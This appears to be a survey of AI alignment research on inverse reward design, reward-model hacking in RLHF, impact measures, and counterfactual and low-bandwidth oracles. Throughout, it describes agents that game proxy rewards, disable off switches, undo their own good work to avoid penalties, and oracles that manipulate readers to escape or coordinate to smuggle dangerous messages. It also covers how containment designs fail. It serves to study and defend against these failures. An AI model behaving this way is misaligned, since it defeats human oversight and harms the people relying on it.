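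Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One goes around a lawn over six cells of dirt, and the other crosses it over two cells of dirt and two of grass. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1. The true penalty for each grass cell is 3 if Alice minds grass and 1 if she doesn't. She can write either number into the proxy. She writes 3, so the robot goes around.

If she minds grass, going around has a true cost of 6 and crossing costs 8. With β = 1, the probability that she would write 3 is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.88. If she doesn't mind it, crossing costs only 4, and the probability is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. A robot that began with even odds is now 88% sure that she minds grass.

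Without the denominators, the robot would learn nothing in this example, because the penalty for going around is 6 whether or not Alice minds grass. The denominators also make the calculation hard. Alice had only two proxies to choose from, but a real designer could write any of an enormous number, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved under that proxy. It then has to add up the results separately for every candidate w*.

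Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies instead of all of them. The other sums over the possible routes through the training map, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then infers the reward as if an expert had demonstrated that behavior β times. β is higher when the robot trusts the designer more.

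### The way around the lava

Now suppose the penalty for lava is either 1 per cell, like dirt, or 20. The training map has no lava, so every route through the map has the same total penalty under both candidates. Alice is therefore equally likely to write her proxy in either case, and the proxy gives the robot no evidence about which candidate is correct. If the robot assigned a probability of 10% to the dangerous candidate, the penalty of 20, before seeing the proxy, it still assigns 10% afterward.

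The robot must then choose between a five-cell route that includes one lava cell and a nine-cell route of only dirt.

| Route | Cost if lava costs 1 | Cost if lava costs 20 | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across lava | 5 | 24 | 6.9 | 24 |
| Dry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot that minimizes the expected cost drives through the lava. It would take the dry route only if it put the chance of danger above 4/19, or about 21%. As in the game with paperclips and staples, it acts on the average of the candidates and ignores the uncertainty it has just calculated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined IRD with risk-averse planning. Their robot samples candidates from its belief and picks the route with the best worst case, which is the dry one. If the lava turns out to be harmless, the dry route is four points worse than driving through it.

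This works only if the sample includes the dangerous candidate. If each of ten draws has a 10% chance of selecting it, the robot would miss it about 35% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got better results by taking the worst case separately for each cell than by taking it for the whole route. They suggest this is because a whole-route calculation needs a single sampled candidate that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

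### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design (IRD) in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They ran four versions and compared IRD with a robot that took the proxy reward literally.

| Version | What the robot observes | How a literal robot goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
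| Side effects | The type of each cell, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava never mattered in training |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no label for lava | A formula fitted to the safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | A program's guess at whether each cell is dirt, grass or target | The program mistakes some lava for the target |

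In the first two versions, the IRD robot reliably avoided the lava and headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. It did about as well with raw observations, although nobody had given it a concept of lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The more lava cells a map contains, the more likely the classifier is to label at least one of them a target, and the IRD robot then has to reason about mislabeled terrain.

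These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but the test favored cautious robots. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly. They also produced the proxy reward functions themselves instead of having other people write them. They drew the proxies at random in the first two versions of the experiment and chose fixed values for the safe terrain in the others.

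### What the robot has to know already

IRD can find the true reward only if the robot's candidates include it or something close to it. In Lavaland, every candidate was a weighted sum of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the features had been the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would have represented the true reward well. They also assumed that a designer's mistakes are random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

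The robot also needs accurate information about which environments the designer had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that Alice's training map had lava on the best route, it will infer from her failure to penalize lava that she doesn't mind it. The robot can also ignore a penalty that Alice did intend. Suppose she thinks of lava and writes in a penalty of 20, but never builds a training map that contains any. The penalty doesn't affect the robot's behavior in training, so the formula gives it no weight. For the robot to account for the penalty, she would have to include the lava maps she imagined in the description of the training environment.

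A risk-averse robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the strange cell on the short route has a 10% chance of being worth −20 and is otherwise worth 50, the short route is worth 39 on average and the dry route −9, but the worst-case planner still takes the dry route. The researchers expected the real solution to be for the robot to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

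### Easier rewards and better questions

The first follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), made the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate reward function for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot treats each function as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the probabilities together. If Alice writes one function for a map with grass and another for a map with lava, the robot learns about grass from the first and about lava from the second.

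Unlike the Lavaland work, this study involved people. Thirty designed rewards for a grid world, and sixty designed them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time, and the resulting robots lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. Designing rewards separately also worked better than interpreting a single reward function with IRD, so the improvement didn't come from the inference alone.

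The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. It mostly disappeared when every environment contained all five, because the designer then had to weigh all five against each other each time. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path they wanted the robot to take, whereas real designers have to decide that themselves, which may be the harder part.

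*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) took up the idea of asking the designer questions. In the paper's example, Alice is training a program to buy plane tickets. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the right ticket, a nonstop flight for $7, and considers the job done. But she also dislikes overnight flights, and the program has never had to choose between paying more and flying overnight. Ordinary IRD only learns that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, both worse than her own. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Her preference for the second shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

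In simulations, as few as five small random questions led to better choices in new environments than full IRD, and carefully chosen questions did better still. However, Mindermann and colleagues note that their method can't infer the weight of a feature missing from the training environment. It therefore helps with Alice's overnight flights, which were on offer in training, but not with lava, which was absent.

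To deal with new features, *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) had the robot collect environments while in use and ask about them in batches. In one simulation, each batch introduced features missing from earlier ones. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 updates to its belief, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. This improves on the original method, but the robot only learns about lava after encountering it, and depends on risk aversion until then.

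With strongly risk-averse settings, the robot in Liampas's simulations tended to stay close to its starting point, a problem he calls "blindness to success". He adds that a robot with an extreme aversion to uncertainty might even choose a harmful action because it was sure of the outcome. The person answering the questions was again a simulation, which knew the true reward function.

### Reward-rational choice

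Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalized the idea from written rewards to almost anything a person does. They treat each piece of behavior as a choice from a set of options, and map each option to the robot behavior it stands for. The probability that someone chooses option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward function she has in mind, ψ(c) is the robot behavior that corresponds to c, and the sum runs over all her options c′. IRD is the case in which the options are reward functions and ψ gives the behavior each one produces in training. The off-switch game is the case in which her options are to press the switch or do nothing.

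The formula also covers ordinary instructions. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of language is equivalent to a standard model of pragmatic interpretation, which makes the 2017 work's comparison with speech exact.

A common formula lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence and work out which kind to ask for next. In tests, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons between two behaviors became more useful later, for fine adjustments.

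The formula depends on the robot knowing which options the person had. Suppose a robot treats not being switched off as mild approval. If its owner was out of the room, she couldn't have switched it off, so the robot would infer approval she never gave. Jeon and colleagues accept that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

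All four projects build on IRD, since each explicitly adopts its way of interpreting a reward function. Three share authors with the original paper, so they are weaker evidence that the idea spread beyond the group that started it.

### Reward hacking in language models

In RLHF the proxy is a reward model, a network trained on people's judgments to predict how they would rate an output. A language model that learns to score well on it can also learn to exploit its errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found something close to the lava problem. They trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models in each set were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, pairs of models from different initial training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses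 was best. The disagreements grew after a language model had been optimized against one of the reward models.

An obvious defense is to use an ensemble of several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, and all give another answer a 6. The first answer wins 7 to 6 on the average, but loses 6 to 3 on the lowest score and 6 to 5 if half the variance is subtracted.

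Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges and mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. When the system generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the two cautious methods prevented reward hacking and improved the final results by up to about 75%. When the language model learned from the scores through PPO, the two methods reduced reward hacking but needed a small penalty for diverging from the original model to eliminate it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance fell.

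Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, were less optimistic. Ensembles helped, especially when the reward models came from different initial training runs, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made the same mistake. Summaries became too short when the researchers trained for factual accuracy and too long when they trained for quality. If all five reward models overrate long answers, the lowest score is still too high, just as IRD fails when every candidate reward function leaves out the danger.

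The lowest-score method closely resembles the worst-case planner in Lavaland, but there is no sign that it came from there. Coste and colleagues don't cite the IRD paper, though they do cite a later paper that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, as one of several studies of reward hacking. They credit worst-case optimization to textbooks on optimization, and the variance penalty to earlier work on reinforcement and imitation learning. The Berkeley group had pointed to older research on risk, including Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios. Both groups probably drew on the same general ideas.

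The two approaches also differ in where their uncertainty comes from. An ensemble is uncertain where its members disagree, but they may agree by accident about something none of them encountered in training. An IRD robot is uncertain about lava because the description it has of the training environment includes none, so Alice could not have tested her reward function there. That is a better reason for doubt, but it requires a description of the training environment and a lot of planning, and nobody has shown how to provide either for a large language model.

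Ensembles also take extra memory and computation because they run several reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) is an attempt to measure uncertainty with less of both. Researchers were still working on the problem at the end of 2025, when *UMM-RM* (2025) listed ensembles, uncertainty-aware objectives, and attempts to make single reward models more robust among the main defenses.

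Like IRD, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown to the agent and the proxy as an approximation of it. But it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. IRD's main idea is that the proxy does depend on the environment where the designer tried it out, which is why the robot can trust Alice's number for grass while doubting her number for lava.

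## Low-impact AI and counterfactual oracles

Two 2017 papers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explore ways to use a powerful AI without first giving it the right goal. Unlike inverse reward design, which aims to infer what the designer meant, their methods leave the flawed goal in place and limit what the AI can gain by pursuing it. A low-impact AI is penalized for changing the world beyond its task. A counterfactual oracle only answers questions, and it gets no reward for the effect its answers have on readers.

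### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from ordinary requests that become dangerous if a very powerful AI carries them out. Shutting down the internet would stop spam, and killing a patient would destroy her cancer cells. Designers could add exceptions to the goal, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose the utility function

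U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u that is fairly easy to approach, so that the AI can't make up for an enormous impact with an enormous gain.

R compares the world with a baseline in which the AI was never switched on. The AI can assign probabilities to that baseline only if it could have happened, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They call the outcome X if the signal arrives and ¬X if it doesn't. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running. The box is meant to keep the AI's mere existence from changing how people behave, not to restrain the AI.

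### Four ways to measure impact

Everything an AI does has some effect, and chaotic processes can make a small effect large. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, since any small event could have swung such a close election. Their measures therefore compare probabilities, which depend on what someone could have predicted beforehand.

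The most concrete measure describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all of them, the penalty is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any combination:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates R itself. The hope is that the AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. But the formula can miss a large change. Suppose the variables would end up in one of 1,000 equally likely combinations without the AI, and in one of 1,000 completely different ones with it. No combination's probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is tiny. Adding up all the changes would reveal the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one that could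 work.

Another measure is the value of knowing that the AI was switched on. It uses a large set of utility functions that together cover roughly everything people might care about. R is the most that this knowledge could change the expected value of any of these functions, given various other facts about the world.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how hard the AI would be to detect later. If a 19th-century Londoner left no trace, he probably had little impact. For an AI, they imagine an ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of data about the world, perhaps fifty years later. The measure is the fraction of the data the reasoner would need to reach odds of about ten to one that the AI had, or hadn't, been switched on. A small fraction means a large impact, so a designer would have to reverse this number before using it as a penalty.

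The last measure compares the overall shape of the two probability distributions without considering what they describe. The standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite here because X is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other. Bounded alternatives exist, but the AI might find a distribution that looks statistically normal while being concentrated on worlds that serve its goal.

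### Letting a chosen effect through

An AI with no impact would be useless. One way to make a low-impact AI useful is to start with a very high μ and lower it until the AI does something. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for a spam filter.

| Action | u | R | U if μ = 0.01 | U if μ = 10 | U if μ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter messages | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.98 | **0.97** | −0.02 |
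| Shut down the internet | 1 | 0.9 | **0.991** | −8 | −899 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Here the AI filters messages whenever μ is between about 0.02 and 980, so a designer lowering μ would easily find a safe value. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that even the news that an AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy or AI development. If that raised R for filtering to 0.9, shutting down the internet would score 0.02 higher than filtering at every μ. The AI would do nothing while μ was above 1.11 and shut down the internet below that, with no safe range between.

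They therefore look for ways to exempt a particular effect from the penalty. The simplest is to leave the AI's message out of the comparison. This blocks other routes to influence but does not make the message itself safe.

A more careful version exempts only a result that could have happened without the AI. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its advice if the AI is off. The AI's owners make an announcement if the chosen stock does better than all the others, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without the AI. The penalty compares the world after the AI's advice succeeds with the world after a lucky guess succeeds. The AI can therefore make success much more likely, but it has to keep everything else much as it would have been after a lucky guess.

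Armstrong and Levinstein's most elaborate example uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice gives the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each AI's goals apply only to worlds where the other is switched off. If Bob is off, the laser misses whatever coordinate Alice gives, so giving the right one has little impact, and the same is true for Bob. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits. In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy objected that people with a complete mathematical model of the laser and asteroid could solve the problem with a safe system that only does mathematics. If the AI had to work out the physics itself, the "correct" coordinate might affect the world in unintended ways. The method also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, because each would have to act as if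 the other were off while watching it move.

Armstrong and Levinstein admit other problems. An AI that can modify itself might change how it estimates probabilities, and therefore the penalty. Many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Making each AI indifferent to the others can patch this, but they note that people stop patching when they can't think of more objections, which doesn't prove the design is safe.

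### Relative reachability

Later researchers called this kind of penalty an impact measure and tested versions of it in small simulated worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of baseline from how to measure distance from it. They credit Armstrong and Levinstein with defining inaction as the AI never being deployed, and use a close variant in which the agent is present but does nothing.

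The two simpler baselines can reward strange behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes the sushi away so that nobody can eat it. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline solves this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too.

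But that baseline leads to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its good work to reduce the penalty. In another test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as impact for the rest of the game. The agent collects its points and then puts the vase back on the belt. An AI that cured a dying patient could have the same reason to let her die afterwards.

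The stepwise baseline addresses offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a revised version of their paper. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no penalty to offset. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, both groups also compare what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

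The stepwise baseline still depends on what doing nothing means. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so an agent at the wheel would incur no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but say such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

To measure distance, they used relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state of the world. Suppose a room has three vases, each either intact or broken, giving eight states. An agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach four of them, a penalty of 4/8. If it breaks all three, it loses seven, a penalty of 7/8. A simpler measure, whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken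 one vase would have no reason to spare the other two. In the tests, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided the bad behavior in all three worlds. But computing it required comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

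R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to earn if it pursued extra goal i after its next action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a factory robot could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three extra goals if it did nothing, but only 4, 8 and 2 after breaking a machine. The values change by a total of 10, out of the 24 it could earn after doing nothing, so the penalty for breaking the machine is about 0.42λ.

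The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that has been switched off can't earn any reward, so disabling its off switch greatly increases the reward it can earn for almost every goal. AUP therefore discourages this without a special rule about switches. The full version achieved the best outcome in all five small test worlds, including one with an off switch. In one world, as few as five randomly generated extra goals were enough to prevent side effects. A version without a model of the environment failed the off-switch test because it couldn't predict the delayed shutdown.

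Turner and colleagues cite the Oxford paper for the idea of limiting changes to features of the environment. AUP is more like Armstrong and Levinstein's other idea, checking a large set of utility functions, but the citation doesn't show that AUP came from that idea. The general approach clearly comes from the Oxford paper through a short chain of citations.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's own options. A common hope was that preserving the agent's ability to pursue many goals would also protect what people care about, but a robot could keep all its own options while blocking a wheelchair user's way to the door.

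*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states and patterns that change on their own. On one task, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On another, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and on a third task it earned less reward than the ordinary agent.

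Later papers mostly use impact measures as parts of other systems. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel still found low impact hard to define formally. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline to penalize harmful side effects. *LCO* (2026) has language-model agents weigh task progress against side effects. This resembles the 2017 formula, but the idea is general enough to have come from elsewhere.

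*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on AUP and cites Armstrong and Levinstein. Its method replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and automatically adjusts the penalty's weight. The weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, until bad outcomes occur at about the rate the user has chosen. This partly answers the 2017 worry about finding a safe μ. It works only for mistakes people can recover from, because the system has to make some of them to find the right weight.

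### The counterfactual oracle

Oxford researchers had already considered limiting an AI to answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls such oracles strictly safer than general AIs, but warns that people could still fall for manipulation or become dependent on them.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017; spelled O'Rorke in later papers) assume the worst case. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would earn the highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Switching it off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also its reason to answer well.

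Their solution is to occasionally erase an answer before anyone sees it, and to reward the oracle only for those answers:

Reward = I_E · S(F, o)

F is the quantity the oracle has to predict and o is its answer. I_E is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual expectation of F. One example is −(F − o)².

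After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read its answer only after that. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring.

A bank run shows the difference. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month. If a trusted oracle publishes a forecast above 50%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank is certain to fail. F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

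| Forecast of failure | Chance of failure if published | Ordinary oracle's expected score | Chance of failure if erased | Counterfactual oracle's expected score after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.09 | 10% | **−0.09** |
| 100% | 100% | **0** | 10% | −0.9 |

An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after publication, does best by forecasting that the bank is certain to fail. The forecast causes a run, the bank fails, and the oracle gets a perfect score. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when its answer is erased unread, so it does best by forecasting 10%, the chance that the bank fails when no one sees a forecast. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the expected reward is −0.0009 for forecasting 10% and −0.009 for forecasting certain failure. The published forecast is therefore 10%, and the depositors stay calm.

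But a counterfactual oracle can be wrong about what happens after people read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. After publication, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without the prediction, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 without the prediction and the network predicted 6, publication raised the company's profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

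### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no, and neither answer is likely to persuade anyone to release it. People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. For example, if it picks one of 11 stocks and that stock performs third best, its reward might be (11 − 3)/(11 − 1) = 0.8.

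An oracle's reward for one question must not depend on later questions, or it could spread a dangerous message over a series of individually harmless answers. Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose the designers consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, the oracles could together produce any of the 1,024 messages, including a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose asking only questions that can be split into parts, and checking and rewarding each part before asking for the next.

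A short list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If "yes, the bank will fail" causes a run, a yes-or-no oracle has the same incentive as the ordinary oracle in the table. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The advantage of this design is that people can use it for judgments that are hard to define in advance. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

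### Objections to counterfactual oracles

A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased answers. If it answers one question a day and the system erases 1% of its answers, it gets three or four scored answers a year. More frequent erasures would speed up learning, but each one leaves its users without an answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the oracle's model of the world. The oracle calculates what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people still read every one. This requires a good model of a situation that never occurs.

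Other oracles can defeat this design. Suppose two oracles forecast whether the bank will fail, each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, and the second oracle always forecasts failure. When the first oracle's answer is erased, the second's is still published 99% of the time and causes a run. The first oracle's expected score is then about −0.80 for forecasting a 10% chance of failure and −0.009 for forecasting certain failure, so it also forecasts failure. Erasing both answers together would fix this. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. But coordinating erasures would be difficult if competing banks or governments owned the oracles. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* accepts that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but argues that the versions people know how to build are less safe than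 some versions they don't know how to build.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, which limits the questions it can usefully answer. It can predict whether a treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. Warnings about future dangers are easier, because readers want to know what will happen if they do nothing, and can then prevent it. But the oracle can't predict how well a rescue plan for the bank would work if the plan is its own advice. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that people consult oracles to be influenced, so influence is "the point rather than a bug". It proposes having the oracle report a set of values, so that the oracle doesn't choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts.

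### Predictors that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction, a term later papers on oracles take from Perdomo and colleagues (2020). *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains how the problem could arise even if nobody trains a system to influence events. A model might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score. Companies might also keep the models with the best records, including those that improved their records by influencing events.

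Its remedy is zero-sum competition, in which one predictor's gain is another's loss. In the bank example, causing a run makes the outcome easier to predict, but if both predictors can foresee the run, both score better and neither gains an advantage. Like the counterfactual oracle, zero-sum competition removes the incentive to steer events, but it doesn't require erasing any answers.

### Scientist AI

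In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. They cited Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper among earlier work on oracles. They also acknowledged that an honest predictor could still affect events and might effectively choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to give.

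Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed a more formal argument for the safety of this kind of AI. The AI learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. The data also distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the AI treats people's goals and opinions as things to explain without adopting them. A separate check withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much compared with staying silent.

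Armstrong and O'Rourke started with an AI with a preference for escaping and removed its reward for doing so, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train Scientist AI so that it is unlikely to develop such preferences at all. They say they took inspiration from the "counter-factual disconnection approach" in a 2017 paper on AI containment by James Babcock and colleagues, and they cite a 2012 Oxford paper on oracles as historical background. These citations link Scientist AI to the Oxford work on oracles, but its training method did not come directly from Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 reward rule.

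They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect such predictors to be very rare among those that training could produce, and nothing in the training favors them. The proof depends on this assumption. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and the paper sets out requirements for labeling the data but doesn't give a complete method.

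Training of this kind gives the AI no reward for causing a bank run, but it doesn't determine which forecast the AI should give when 10% and 100% would both be accurate once published. A user could avoid the ambiguity by asking how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast, which is the question a counterfactual oracle answers.

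## Whether reward-learning theory led to learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the usual way to turn a language model into a chat assistant, closely resembles what the Berkeley group had proposed. In both cases, designers stop trying to write down exactly what people want, and the machine learns it from what people do. RLHF would probably have developed as it did without the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the off-switch game and inverse reward design, or the Oxford work of the same years, because its main parts are older than those papers. The theory is more likely to have influenced why some researchers worked on RLHF, and it clearly shaped later criticism of the method.

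### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They did it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
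2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher.

The second step treats a ranking as a set of pairwise contests, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

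P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives times for soft and hard yolks and scores 1.5, while answer B gives a single time and scores 0.5. The formula predicts that a contractor will choose A with probability e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.73. Training widens the gap between the scores a little each time a contractor chooses A, and narrows it by more each time one chooses B, because the formula gave B only a 27% chance. If 73% of contractors choose A, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the prediction unchanged, since it depends only on the gap.

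In the third step, the language model doesn't maximize the score alone. Its reward for an answer y is

r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the current model gives that answer and ρ(y) is the probability that the model from the first step would have given it. The subtracted term discourages the model from drifting toward strange answers that the reward model never learned to judge. If β is 0.05, an answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses about 0.35 points.

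In theory, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the original model gave the two egg answers equally often, this policy would give A about 485 million times as often as B, even though 27% of contractors preferred B. Training usually stops well before this optimum, but the calculation shows how RLHF can turn a moderate majority among raters into near-uniform behavior.

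The method worked very well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

### The technical ancestry

Russell worked on this subject long before the Berkeley center existed. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), he and Andrew Ng presented methods for recovering a reward function from an expert's behavior. Christiano, Leike and colleagues cite that paper in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), but explain that they needed another method because inverse reinforcement learning requires demonstrations. Nobody can demonstrate how a simulated one-legged robot should do a backflip, though people can recognize a good one.

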